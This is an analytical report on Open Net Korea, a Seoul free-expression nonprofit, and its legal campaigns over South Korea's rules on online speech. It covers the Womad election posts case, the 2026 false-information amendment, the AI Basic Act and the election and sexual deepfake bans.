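# Open Net Korea and the Regulation of AI in South Korea

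## Open Net and Korea's rules for removing online speech

Open Net Korea (오픈넷) is a nonprofit organisation in Seoul that campaigns for free expression and an open internet. K.S. Park (Kyung Sin Park), a law professor at Korea University, co-founded it in February 2013. Kim Keechang and Nam Heesob were also leading figures. It grew out of two older projects, the website OpenWeb and the Internet Law Clinic at Korea University Law School. It works on speech, privacy, intellectual property, net neutrality, open government and rules on innovation. It lists three staff members and takes donations from the public. In January 2014 it became the first Korean NGO to accept bitcoin donations.

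One of Open Net's first campaigns concerned online payments. Korean law then required a government-backed certificate for any payment above 300,000 won (about US$300), and buyers had to install several plugins to use one. Open Net petitioned for an official audit of the financial regulator, lobbied for two amending bills and asked users to write to legislators. It still uses much the same methods, but now spends more time in court. Open Net says that in 2024 it filed opinions on half a dozen proposed laws and ran or supported constitutional, criminal and administrative cases. It also joined briefs to US courts on Montana's TikTok ban and on Texas and Florida laws about how platforms moderate political content.

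Park had worked within the system he criticised. He was a commissioner of the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC) from 2011 to 2014, according to his UCI Law faculty profile, *Kyung Sin Park "KS"*. The commission reviewed broadcast and online content and asked platforms and networks to remove or block it. Park had a poor relationship with the commission, and the US digital-rights group EFF cited his story as evidence that it did not tolerate dissent. He also helped write the Manila Principles, a set of civil-society rules on when platforms should answer for what their users post. He and his organisations helped defeat laws in court, including the internet real-name rule and the "Minerva" law, which punished the spreading of false news. The National Assembly has since taken up the issue of false news more than once.

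### The law behind the disputes

Open Net's arguments start from Article 21 of the Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and forbids censorship. Several ordinary statutes nevertheless restrict speech. Korean courts can convict people of criminal defamation for true statements, and Open Net has fought this offence through the case of "Bad Fathers", a website that named parents who did not pay child support. A jury and the trial judges acquitted the site's operator, but the defence lost in the higher courts, and the case ended in January 2024. Open Net began a new constitutional complaint a month later. In September 2024 it also backed a bill to limit the offence to facts that invade someone's privacy. The reform was still outstanding in October 2026, when the reporter 박 (2026), in *[7·7법 점검] ③ 중복 규제에 후속 입법 필요... '사실적시 명예훼손죄' 정비가 핵심*, treated it as the main piece of unfinished legislation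 on online speech.

A constitutional complaint asks the Constitutional Court to strike down a law or state act that violates basic rights. Complaints can take years to resolve. One that Open Net filed in July 2020 over phone-location tracking during the pandemic failed in April 2024, and another from March 2021, against what the organisation calls the "Internet censorship surveillance law", was still pending at the end of 2024, according to Open Net. On 28 January 2026, Open Net filed a complaint against the ban on political activity by foreign nationals. 장 (2026) reported in *‘과잉금지 원칙’ 꺼내든 헌재… 정치적 표현의 자유 영역 넓혔다* that the Court ruled on 26 November against provisions restricting the political expression of foreigners living in Korea. That ruling may have come on a complaint filed by someone other than Open Net.

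Most removals involve no judge. Article 44-2 of the Network Act, the main statute on online content, sets up a notice-and-takedown rule, under which a platform removes content after someone complains that it is unlawful. According to Freedom House's *South Korea*, a country report on internet freedom, the platform must hide the post at once for 30 days and delete it if the author neither revises it nor appeals in that time. In other countries, a platform often gains protection from liability by removing a post, but can leave it up and accept the risk if it believes the post is lawful. Open Net argues that Korean platforms have no such choice, because the duty applies whether or not the post breaks any law. It estimates that platforms remove thousands of posts a day that they themselves consider lawful.

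The Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC) had nine members, six nominated by the president and the majority party and three by the opposition. According to Freedom House, it reported 220,403 blocked websites or pages in 2023. A provider that ignored its orders risked a fine of up to 20 million won or two years in prison for those responsible. One of the blocked sites belonged to Women on Web, a Canadian group that gives information on contraception and abortion. Open Net sued to lift the block. A coalition supported the suit in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), arguing that the block cut women off from vital health information. The trial and appeal courts upheld the block, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without a hearing.

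In October 2025 the 방송미디어통신심의위원회 (roughly, the Broadcasting, Media and Communications Standards Commission) took over the KCSC's work, although Open Net's English releases still use the old name. Under President Yoon Suk-yeol, a whistleblower had reported that the KCSC's chair, Ryu Hee-rim, enlisted relatives and acquaintances to file complaints against Newstapa, a news site that had investigated the president. The Democratic Party backed the reform because it wanted a chair whom the Assembly could impeach. Open Net had joined calls for Ryu to resign but opposed this remedy. In *The Audiovisual Media and Communications Review Committee Will Become an Administrative Censorship Body* (2025), it and other civil-society groups argued that a politically appointed chair would make the commission an arm of government and its removals censorship, which Article 21 forbids. They asked the Assembly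 to cut the commission's powers and move towards independent self-regulation. Formal independence had done little to prevent the Ryu affair, so the argument for fewer powers looks stronger than the argument for keeping the old structure.

### The Womad posts

Election commissions can also have posts deleted under Article 82-4 of the Public Official Election Act. Through information requests that began in 2016, Open Net obtained the totals: 17,101 posts in the 20th general election, 40,222 in the 19th presidential election and 54,716 in the 21st general election, held in 2020. The organisation believes that many of these deletions rested on arbitrary readings of the law. Checking whether the commissions applied the law correctly would require examining particular posts, which the totals do not identify.

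On 13 April 2020, two days before the general election, the Daejeon election commission asked the operator of Womad, an online community for women, to delete three posts. It relied on Article 110(2) of the Election Act, which forbids publicly disparaging or insulting a region, its people or a sex in relation to a party, a candidate or a candidate's close family for the purpose of election campaigning. Open Net sued on the operator's behalf on 22 December 2020. It argued that the posts were not campaigning and that the commission had merely reacted to insults against men that happened to appear at election time.

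The Daejeon High Court sided with the commission in April 2023. It reasoned that an insult needed only some connection with a party or candidate, and that insulting men for supporting or failing to support someone would qualify.

On 11 December 2025 the Supreme Court (대법원) unanimously overturned that decision. Its ruling, *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025), considerably narrows Article 110(2). Under the ruling, "campaigning" means active, planned conduct that an outside observer can recognise as aimed at electing or defeating a particular candidate. An insult is "in relation to" a party or candidate only if its content directly concerns them in a way that could affect the candidate's election; a link between the act and a party is not enough. If a word is ambiguous or newly coined, a court must first determine its meaning from the context.

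The court then applied this to each post. The first was campaigning, since it urged readers to vote for right-wing parties and warned that a left-wing victory would lead to union with the North and the end of the Republic. But one of its slurs referred to Womad's own members and another to the speakers in some shared videos, while a crude nickname for the party expressed dislike of its politics and had nothing to do with sex. The second post attacked a journalist or news outlet for singling out two women from a long list of candidates with criminal records. The women belonged to different parties, so the justices found no aim of getting either elected, and the insult was directed at the journalist. The third post raged at an unidentified man who had thrown a stone at a party member campaigning for a woman candidate, and the justices read it as anger about a crime.

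None of the posts broke Article 110(2), so the commission had no ground for its request, and the case went back to the High Court. This was a clear win for Open Net, but only on statutory grounds. Open Net had also asked in February 2024 for constitutional review of Article 110(2), but the justices decided the appeal without ruling on its constitutionality. The commission had acted two days before the vote. The ruling came five years and eight months after the vote, by which time another general election had taken place.

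### Satire, edited video and the bills of 2023

The same dispute arose over a manipulated video in the winter of 2023–24. Police asked the KCSC to review a 45-second TikTok clip, "Virtual Conscience Confession Speech of President Yoon", as defamation. Its maker had edited footage so that Yoon seemed to deliver a speech disparaging himself. In February 2024 the KCSC asked platforms to delete and block it. Open Net objected that the commission had used its rule against content "causing social confusion" to shield the president from criticism. Police then investigated the maker, and in April eight civil-society groups posted their own satire of the president in protest.

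A year later, on 18 February 2025, the KCSC blocked two more videos. One was an animation that put the faces of Yoon and his wife on figures in a jail. The other altered real footage to show him drinking, smoking and calling himself a monster who was destroying liberal democracy, and carried a notice saying it was AI-generated and not real. In *[Joint Statement] Condemns the KCSC for which censors satire contents* (2025), Open Net and its allies called both plainly fictional. The second case matters more for AI policy because labels are the remedy lawmakers most often propose, and this label did not keep the video online. A notice can drop off when users clip and repost a video, which is a reason to watch for misleading copies but a weak reason to block the labelled original.

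In December 2023 Open Net (2023) opposed two bills to amend the Network Act. One, by Representative Park Sung-jung, would have banned photographs, video or audio of a person's face, body or voice edited against that person's will, with a penalty of up to seven years in prison. Open Net pointed out that almost every published video is edited, if only by trimming or adding subtitles. The ban would therefore have covered ordinary news reports and parody as well as deepfakes, and a politician could have used it against unflattering coverage.

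Representative Yoon Doo-hyun's bill dealt with "false and manipulated information", which it defined as information manipulated through falsehood or distortion so that the public believes it is accurate. Open Net thought "distortion" and "misleading" were too vague to guide speakers or platforms, since even satire misleads some people. It also objected that officials would decide what is true before a court did. Some true claims cannot be proved when people first make them, often because the accused party holds the evidence, and a regulator could class them as false. Finally, the bill let anyone demand removal, whereas existing law reserves that right for the injured person. A wealthy politician or company could hire people to file complaints in bulk.

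The argument for faster removal is that courts are slow. The Womad litigation shows that a speaker can wait more than five years for a court ruling, and the victim of a faked video could wait as long. If the video targets a candidate in the last week of a campaign, a ruling after the election would come too late to help. Open Net replies that defamation and false statements about candidates are already crimes, and that the KCSC and the 30-day takedown procedure already allow content to be taken down before a court rules. This reply is persuasive when a fake harms an identifiable person, but less so when the fake defames nobody in particular, as with an invented account of a historical event.

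### The law of July 2026

Neither bill passed, but the idea survived into a new parliamentary term and then a new government. According to DW's *South Korea's 'fake news' law tests press autonomy* (2026), the Assembly approved a Democratic Party amendment to the Network Act on 24 December 2025 by 170 votes to 3, with many opposition members boycotting. The government said it needed the changes to manage a fast-changing media landscape. Two weeks before the vote, Open Net and nine other groups had demanded the amendment's withdrawal, complaining in *Demand to Halt the Rushed and Unilateral Passage* (2026) of a deal made behind closed doors without a public hearing.

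The amendment took effect on 7 July 2026. The law firm Shin & Kim describes its provisions in *불법·허위조작정보 유통 방지를 위한 정보통신망법 시행령 국무회의 통과* (2026). The main duties fall on social networks, forums and video-sharing services with at least a million daily users. A court may award up to five times the proven loss against people who publish for a living, if they earn money from their posts and have either 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 views a month. The regulator may fine a commercial publisher up to 1 billion won if it twice spreads material that a final judgment has already found illegal or false. Courts can also dismiss damages suits that aim to obstruct legitimate criticism. The regulator designated nine platforms: Naver, Kakao, Daum, Nate, DC Inside, Google, Meta, X and TikTok. 반 (2026) explained in *네이버·구글 등 9곳, ‘허위정보방지법’ 적용받는다* that these platforms must set criteria for judging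 false and manipulated information, handle reports about it and publish transparency reports.

This partly answers the objections of 2023. According to 안 (2026), in *네이버·카카오·구글·디시인사이드 등 8곳, 허위조작정보 대상*, the regulator told reporters that the courts make the final decision on falsity. The government can order corrections only of illegal information and leaves false and manipulated information to the platforms. But the platforms must then judge what is false, and they have a strong incentive to delete when in doubt. In *An Open Inquiry to the ICT Committee* (2026), Open Net and its partners asked why the Assembly had gone beyond the EU's Digital Services Act, whose removal procedure covers only illegal content, and how it meant to prevent over-removal. According to 서 (2026), in *입법조사처 "7·7 정통망법, 표현의 자유 위축 우려…별도 온라인 안전법 필요"*, the National Assembly's own research service later also warned of self-censorship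 and "private censorship" and proposed a separate online safety law.

Early practice has been milder than the critics feared. Platforms can refer hard cases to the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), an industry body. None of its first 23 reviews found false and manipulated information, according to 변 (2026), in *허위·조작 KISO 첫 심의 23건 모두 '해당없음'…3가지 요건 충족 안돼*, because KISO looks not only for falsity but also for a harmful or self-serving purpose and for damage to someone's rights or the public interest. On 22 September it found its first three cases among 11 posts. According to 변 (2026), in *KISO 허위조작정보 조치 사례 나왔다…입법조사처는 “규제 재정비 필요*, one promoted earthen beds by blaming concrete floors for tuberculosis, one passed off another firm's photographs as the poster's own work, and one used an AI-made newspaper page to distort the history of the Gwangju uprising of May 1980. These decisions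 are sensible, but they cover only posts that platforms chose to refer and don't show what the companies delete on their own. The regulator cannot fill that gap. By early September only DC Inside had handed over its policy, and the regulator's chair admitted to having no means of compelling the other eight platforms, according to 서 (2026), in *플랫폼 9곳 중 1곳만 자율규제 자료 제출…방미통위원장 "강제수단 미비*.

In July, the Constitutional Court dismissed one lawyer's complaint against the law without ruling on the merits (홍, 2026, *헌재, 가짜뉴스법 헌법소원 각하*), so the constitutional question remains undecided. A repeal bill has been before the Assembly since 30 July (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Republic of Korea*). Another bill would restrict speech further by making "mocking and hate information" illegal. Open Net (2026) announced its opposition to that bill in June.

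Platforms have few duties specific to AI-generated content. They must handle an AI-made fake under the July rules like any other, and separate laws cover election and sexual deepfakes. The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law, requires AI business operators to label AI output. These are companies that develop AI or use it to provide products and services. The lawyer Park Ji-yeon pointed out at a seminar that no clear rule obliges a social network to keep the label once a user uploads the file, and she wants a separate statute for this, as 홍 (2026) reported in November 2026 in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…”별도 법률로 규율해야*. Naver and Kakao have their own labelling policies for sellers on their shopping services, and by August they had relaxed them to exempt simple photo editing, according to 현 (2026), in *플랫폼 업계, 'AI 생성물 표시' 규제 적정선 찾기…판매자 부담 완화에 초점*. The science ministry planned a public hearing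 on changes to the AI Basic Act for December.

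## Open Net's case against the AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act merged 19 bills. By Shin & Kim's count, members of the ruling party sponsored five, the opposition sponsored 12, and the two sides sponsored two together. The previous Assembly had also worked on a merged bill. In February 2023 BSA (2023), an association of software companies, expected it to build on a bill by Yoon Doo-hyun, who also sponsored one of the false-information bills that Open Net opposed. That Assembly ended without passing an AI law. The next one passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. South Korea became the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to have a general law on AI.

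Much of the Act promotes industry by supporting start-ups, data centres and training data. Articles 31 to 36 set out companies' duties, and the most detailed ones apply to high-impact AI. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten fields in which AI can count as high-impact, including energy, medical devices, nuclear plants, biometric identification in criminal investigations, hiring and loan decisions, public benefits and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree. A system in one of these fields counts as high-impact only if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights.

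| Article | Duty | If an operator breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative or high-impact AI | Fine |
| 31(2) | Label the output of generative AI | Ministry order, then a fine for ignoring it |
| 31(3) | Make clear to users that realistic sound, images or video came from AI | Ministry order, then a fine for ignoring it |
| 32 | Above a threshold of computing power used in training: assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | Ministry order, then a fine for ignoring it |
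| 33 | Check in advance whether the AI is high-impact | No penalty |
| 34 | For high-impact AI: manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep human control and records | Ministry order, then a fine for ignoring it |
| 35 | Make an effort to assess how high-impact AI affects basic rights | No penalty |
| 36 | For foreign operators above a certain size: appoint a representative in Korea | Fine |

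The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. Article 40 lets the ministry inspect premises, demand data and order an operator to stop or correct a breach. Article 43 caps fines at 30 million won, or about US$20,400 according to PYMNTS. Chambers' *A New Era for AI* gives three grounds for a fine: ignoring an order, failing to give advance notice and failing to appoint a representative. The EU's maximum fine is 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

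Open Net's documented criticism of the Act came after the Assembly passed it. Open Net's activity report for 2024 lists no opinion on the AI bills. Its AI work that year concerned the privacy of pupils who would use the education ministry's AI textbooks. The detailed criticism dates from October 2025 and comes from Park. He wrote the chapter on South Korea in a report on AI and free expression led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. The chapter is his own writing, not a formal submission by Open Net. He also gave a speech at the think tank's summit in Nashville, which Open Net (2025) published as its own contribution. Park may have made some of these points earlier, since Open Net's website also lists his comments at a Korea AI Summit in December 2022 and another talk on the country's AI policies and law.

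### AI as automated thinking

Park's chapter treats AI as the latest in a long series of inventions that automated farming, transport and computation. Park accepts that automation amplifies an activity's existing risks and that this can justify regulation. Drivers, for example, need a licence, unlike pedestrians, because a car can do far more damage.

Park bases his argument on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the idea that society may restrict only conduct that harms others. He says AI automates thinking, or decision-making, and the law protects thinking and imagining because they harm nobody by themselves. Any danger must therefore come from the activity to which someone applies the thinking. If a self-driving car causes a crash, for example, the risk comes from driving. Park concludes that rules should depend on the risk of the use, not the choice of software.

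Park adds that governments never regulated ordinary programs for writing or drawing, although these also magnify the harm that words and pictures can do. He doesn't think the use of a large language model is a reason to start. He argues that a writer who once consulted 20 books can now draw on a billion, most of them useless for the task, and that a ten-year-old can produce an article of similar quality. In his view, this opens an elite activity to more people and adds no inherent danger. In Nashville, he made the same complaint about the EU's AI Act, which he considers the model for Korea's.

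The argument is strongest for writing, where AI helps people say things they could have said anyway, and weaker for decisions about other people. A bank that rejects a loan application affects the applicant, and the law can limit its reasons whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Park can accept this, since his test depends on the use. He has more difficulty with his own premise about automation. Automation is a benefit when it helps more people write a good article, but it increases risk when it lets more people fake a voice or run a convincing fraud, and that increase comes from the software.

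The Act's wording partly supports Park's argument. It defines AI as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment. Four civil society groups had criticised this definition in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a joint opinion on 11 of the bills. They were the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the digital-rights group Jinbonet and the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They pointed out that older software also imitated parts of human intelligence, and that translation programs existed long before neural networks. Special burdens on AI are hard to defend if the law cannot separate AI from earlier software. The final Act partly fixes this by also defining an "AI system" as one that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with some degree of autonomy, which is close to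 the OECD wording that the groups had recommended.

### Labels and the journalist who uses ChatGPT

Park regards the notices and labels required by Article 31 as compelled speech, meaning statements the law requires from people who would rather not make them. He argues that free expression includes a right to speak anonymously, and even in code that others cannot read. The state would then need a good reason to make speakers reveal that they used AI.

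Park's main example is a journalist at a commercial outlet who uses ChatGPT to improve an article. The Act counts anything developed, produced or distributed with the help of AI as an AI product. On Park's reading, the article becomes an AI product, and its readers must receive a notice or label. He expects the same requirement to apply to academics and novelists who use Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. It would not apply to a casual YouTuber, because the Act covers only businesses.

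The ministry has since taken a narrower view. According to Digital Policy Alert, it released its revised transparency guidelines on 27 January 2026, three months after Park's chapter appeared. Shin & Kim explain in a newsletter that people who only use AI output in their own content are users, and users have no duties under Article 31. The firm gives the example of a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora, and the guidelines mention the producer of a film that contains AI-generated graphics. Neither example involves a journalist, and Shin & Kim warn that a business's status depends on what it does. Still, a newspaper that prints an article improved with ChatGPT is in much the same position as the film producer. If the newspaper offers its readers a chatbot, however, it becomes an operator because it provides an AI service.

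The Copilot example has a similar problem. The duty falls on the company that provides the service to users, here Microsoft. For writing tools, the guidelines accept a logo on the screen and a notice before use instead of a label on each result. If users can download the text as a file, the provider must mark the file, but a header or metadata is enough. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* adds that the enforcement decree waives the transparency duties where the use of AI is already obvious. The rules are stricter for deepfakes. A video must normally carry a visible label for as long as the AI-generated part lasts, though artistic works can use a less intrusive or invisible label.

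In practice, the Act mostly requires software companies to give short factual notices. These don't reveal who wrote a text, so Park's comparison with anonymous speech is weak. The journalist can also remove the watermark, since Shin & Kim see no legal basis for punishing users who do.

Two problems remain. The guidelines are only the ministry's interpretation of a broadly worded statute, and a later minister could revise them without a vote in the Assembly. Lawmakers have also proposed amending the Network Act to require people who post AI-generated content to label it. That duty would fall on individual speakers, perhaps including the casual YouTuber whom Park thought safe, so the compelled-speech objection is much stronger against this bill than against the AI Basic Act.

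### Compute thresholds, checks and orders

Article 32 requires the operator of any AI trained with more than a set amount of computing power to look for risks, reduce them and report the results. Park objects that speech should be restricted only when it creates a "clear and present danger", a test from US law, and that the government has not shown any such danger from large models. But Article 32 does not restrict what anyone may say with a model, and governments ask the makers of cars and medicines for similar safety work before anybody gets hurt.

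The more important disagreement is whether rules can always be based on how a model is used. A general-purpose model has no single use when a company trains it, and the businesses that later build on it may be unable to examine it properly. The four civil society groups wanted safety duties for large general-purpose models partly because they expected companies to use these models to make predictions and decisions as well as to generate text. However, compute is a crude measure of risk, and an operator whose model is just above the compute threshold may have to do the paperwork for a harmless product.

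Park also says that Article 32 and the duty to label carry no penalty. This is true of a first breach. But under Article 40 the ministry can investigate a breach of either and order a correction, and an operator that ignores the order can be fined.

Park overstates what Article 33 requires. He argues that it "effectively forces submission to the government of all AI businesses", because they must work out in advance whether their AI is high-impact and, if necessary, check with the ministry. The advance assessment is compulsory, but asking the ministry is optional, as IAPP explains, and there is no fine for skipping the assessment or getting it wrong. A company that decides its product is not high-impact does not have to disclose its assessment.

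Companies still face some pressure to ask the ministry whether their AI is "high-impact", because the definition leaves room for doubt and a company that gets the answer wrong may later find that it has neglected the duties in Article 34. Korean firms feared that officials would apply the term widely, according to a March 2025 report by the Center for Free Enterprise, a Seoul think tank. Cautious companies will probably consult the ministry more often than they need to. Park himself says that this falls short of prior restraint, since the Act does not require government approval to use AI. The compulsory disclosure in Article 32 affects only operators above the compute threshold.

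Prior restraint means stopping expression before a court has found it unlawful, and Park raises this objection mainly against the ministry's orders. He cites rulings from the United States, France, Turkey and elsewhere against administrative bodies that restrict communication without judicial review. Open Net has long made the same case against the KCSC's removal of online posts. Most orders under the AI Basic Act would be different, because they would require a company to add a label or write a risk plan without restricting the content itself. Park concedes that safety measures target harms and that labelling rules do not directly block speech. His objection is stronger against an order that takes a whole service offline. The company could sue, but it might wait years for a ruling, as the operator of Womad did.

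Park also objects to Article 36, arguing that a foreign company loses its right to communicate anonymously if it must appoint a representative in Korea. This is his least convincing point. The duty applies only to companies above certain levels of users or revenue, and companies of that size are rarely anonymous. He notes that domestic companies have no such duty, but the ministry can already reach them at a Korean address.

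### Is an extra layer for high-impact AI reasonable?

Park's two texts of October 2025 differ on high-impact AI. In the chapter, he finds the effect on free speech "generally contained" because the Act targets uses that could affect safety or rights. Most of the listed fields are already heavily regulated. He writes that one more layer of rules "seems reasonable" where a machine takes over the decision in such a field.

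In the Nashville speech he draws a different conclusion from the fact that these fields already have rules. He argues that extra duties on AI make it harder to meet the existing standards with the new software. This could discourage AI that makes safer and more ethical decisions, and so leave the fields "less safe and less fair". He also worries that the government's large role in vetting high-impact AI could lead to censorship.

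The two views are compatible if the extra layer is justified in principle but the Act makes it too heavy. But Park did not say which duties in Article 34 are excessive, or give an example of a hospital or employer that had abandoned a better system because of them. His claim also depends on whether the AI is better than the people it replaces. Risk plans and records are one way to find out, so the chapter's position is easier to defend than the speech's.

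Park supported some public intervention. In Nashville he called for wider access to training data, better protection of the personal data in it, and work to remove bias and falsehood.

### Too weak or too heavy

The four civil society groups thought the bills required too little of companies. Only one of the 11 bills they reviewed banned any kind of AI, and it left the list of bans to a decree. The groups contrasted this with the EU, which prohibits practices such as social scoring and building face-recognition databases from pictures scraped from the internet. They also wanted an independent regulator, because the science ministry was mainly interested in promoting the industry.

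Their most important complaint concerned the people AI makes decisions about. The bills protected "users", but when a welfare office uses AI to decide who qualifies for a benefit, the user may be the office, and the applicant could have no right to an explanation or an appeal. A suspect may never find out that the police profiled them with AI. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's June 2026 interview *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights was still warning about scattered and often invisible harms.

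The final Act met few of these demands. It bans no AI practices and gives no remedy to people affected by AI, as Oh Byung-il complained in a March 2025 article that Park's chapter cites. It exempts national defence and security, although the groups had wanted military and intelligence uses on the high-risk list. Article 35, as quoted in the ministry's 2026 impact-assessment guideline, requires operators only to "endeavour" to assess how high-impact AI affects basic rights. The groups did better on penalties. Most of the bills had none for breaches of the high-impact duties, but the Act does allow a fine once an operator has ignored an order.

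Park reports Oh's criticisms without adopting them, but his own principle that the danger lies in how AI is used supports the demand for a remedy. If that is right, the law should protect people who lose a loan or a benefit through that use, and a right to challenge the decision would not restrict anyone's speech.

Industry thought the Act too vague and too burdensome. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) argued that the term "AI business operator" covered too many different actors and asked the ministry to separate developers from the companies that deploy their systems. The civil society groups had raised the same problem a year earlier, asking whether a hospital that buys diagnostic software is an operator or a user. But CCIA wanted "user" to mean the final recipient of a product, while the groups wanted rights for people who never use the product.

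ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) praised the Act's support for industry but called its regulatory triggers blunt. The think tank asked the Assembly to narrow the definition of AI to systems that create new problems for regulators. In the Korean edition, ITIF added that compute thresholds, labels and high-impact status would produce paperwork but little accountability. In October 2025, BSA reported fears that the Act's duties would hold back innovation and investment.

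Park agrees with industry that the Act burdens a type of software, but he thinks the burden falls on speech, and in his chapter he accepts extra rules for dangerous uses. The civil society groups have the better case on high-impact AI, because the Act imposes duties on companies but gives almost nothing to the person affected by a decision.

### The decree, the delay and the amendments

The ministry published its first drafts of the decree and guidelines on 8 September 2025, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A formal comment period on the decree ran from 12 November to 22 December. Industry got at least one of its requests. CCIA had proposed that deployers give users the advance notice, and the final decree places the transparency duties only on the operator that serves the users.

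The Ministry of Science and ICT also promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. Until then, it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. This makes Park's fear of ministry orders less urgent, but also leaves people few ways to complain about a harmful system.

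The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it had taken effect. Some changes applied from 22 January 2026 and the rest were due on 21 July. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the changes favour AI products in public procurement, support start-ups and research institutes, and help pay for AI services. They also give "AI-vulnerable groups" a say in policy. Under the draft decree, these groups include disabled people, people over 65, jobseekers and farmers. The amendment defines them by their difficulty in using AI, so it does not meet the demand for rights against decisions that AI makes.

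More changes are likely. On 24 August 2026 BSA asked the ministry to postpone a draft notice on how operators should carry out Article 32, because the ministry was already working on improving the Act itself. The public hearing is planned for December, and the grace period lasts until at least late January 2027. The government may therefore begin to rewrite the duties before it has fined anyone for breaching them.

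## The election and sexual deepfake laws

The AI Basic Act allows deepfakes if the company that provides them labels them. Two other laws make some deepfakes a crime, whoever produces them. Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act covers election campaigning, and Article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes covers sexual material. Park called both laws "knee-jerk reactions" in the Nashville speech that Open Net published, but he accepts much more of the sexual crimes law than of the election law.

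### The 90-day election ban

The Assembly passed Article 82-8 in December 2023, a few months before a general election. From 90 days before a vote until election day, nobody may make, edit, distribute, show or post a deepfake for campaigning. The article defines deepfakes as virtual sound, images or video made with AI that are difficult to distinguish from reality. A breach carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Before the 90 days begin, campaigners may use deepfakes if they label them according to the National Election Commission's rules.

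Open Net filed a constitutional complaint against the ban on 1 October 2025. Open Net (2025) objected that the ban takes no account of anything that could make a deepfake harmful. It applies whether the content is true or false, whether or not the person shown consented, and even if the deepfake is labeled as AI-made. People who only share a deepfake face the same penalty as its maker.

Open Net lists several kinds of speech that the ban could cover. A voter might use satire to question a candidate's fitness for office, or recreate a well-documented event of which no footage survives. A candidate might illustrate a campaign promise or improve the weather in a picture. Someone who fears retaliation might campaign behind an invented face. The candidate's own video is the strongest example, since it may not deceive or harm anyone, yet the candidate could go to prison for it. The recreated event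 is the weakest, because voters cannot tell which details of a realistic scene the maker invented and could be badly misled if the facts are in dispute.

In the complaint, Open Net also questions whether the country needed a new offence. Before the ban, the commission had said that the existing offence of making false statements about candidates covered deepfakes presenting false facts. Open Net relies on Constitutional Court decisions from 2022 and 2023, which allow only the minimum necessary limits on political speech during elections. A ban on every realistic deepfake is hard to call the minimum if banning only deceptive ones would protect voters equally well.

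### What the commission counts as a deepfake

The words "difficult to distinguish from reality" seem to leave room for obvious parody, but how much depends largely on the election commission, which has published examples. According to 김 in the legal newspaper 한국법률일보, the commission warned voters on 23 April 2025 that posting an AI image to support or oppose a candidate could be a crime. Many Koreans were using AI at the time to turn their profile pictures into Studio Ghibli-style drawings. The commission gave more detail in March 2026 in its casebook for that year's local elections, *정치관계법 사례예시집*. The table combines examples from the warning and the casebook.

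| Material used within 90 days of the vote | The commission's view |
|---|---|
| A deepfake image or cloned voice of a candidate, posted with an endorsement | Illegal |
| A deepfake about a candidate, posted with a call to defeat that candidate | Illegal |
| A cartoon figure with a candidate's real voice | Illegal if viewers could mistake the situation for a real one |
| A picture that someone edited by hand in ordinary Photoshop | Outside the ban |
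| A picture made with the AI functions of more advanced software | Possibly illegal |
| A screenshot of text from a chatbot | Outside the ban |
| A deepfake in a lawmaker's report on their own work | Legal if it does not amount to campaigning |
| A deepfake by someone else publicising that lawmaker's work | Illegal |

The commission judges realism by a viewer's first impression, even if people could recognise the fake by studying it closely or by using what they know about deepfakes or the subject. This exempts a crude cartoon but not a photorealistic joke. Political satire often depends on background knowledge. Voters who see realistic footage of a candidate calmly confessing to be a monster know that it is fake because no candidate would say that. Under the commission's test, neither that knowledge nor a label helps the satirist.

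The campaigning requirement gives satirists somewhat more protection. The Election Act does not count a simple opinion about an election as campaigning, and the Supreme Court interpreted the term narrowly in the Womad case. A video that only mocks a politician may therefore be legal. But its maker has to predict how officials will interpret it, and ridicule in the last week of a campaign can easily look like an attempt to defeat the politician.

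The examples also support Open Net's complaint that the law punishes a technique. Park similarly warned in his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues that a candidate could face prosecution for using AI to look younger in a profile photo. On the commission's reading, a designer who makes the same change by hand is safe from prosecution, even though voters see the same picture.

The exception for lawmakers' reports raises a different problem because it favors incumbents. Sitting politicians may use deepfakes to describe their record during the 90 days, while a challenger who has never held office has no record to report. The commission says the exception does not cover campaigning, but an incumbent still gains some publicity from it.

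### Enforcement in two elections

The presidential election of June 2025 followed President Yoon's removal in April, so the whole official campaign fell within the ban. The commission set up a special team on 9 April to look for illegal posts. Staff examined suspicious posts themselves, then ran detection software, then consulted AI experts. If they found a breach, they asked the website to delete the post.

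The commission responded mainly by requesting that posts be deleted, making 10,510 such requests in that election, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. It took legal action much less often. Five days before the vote, OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, recorded action against three people.

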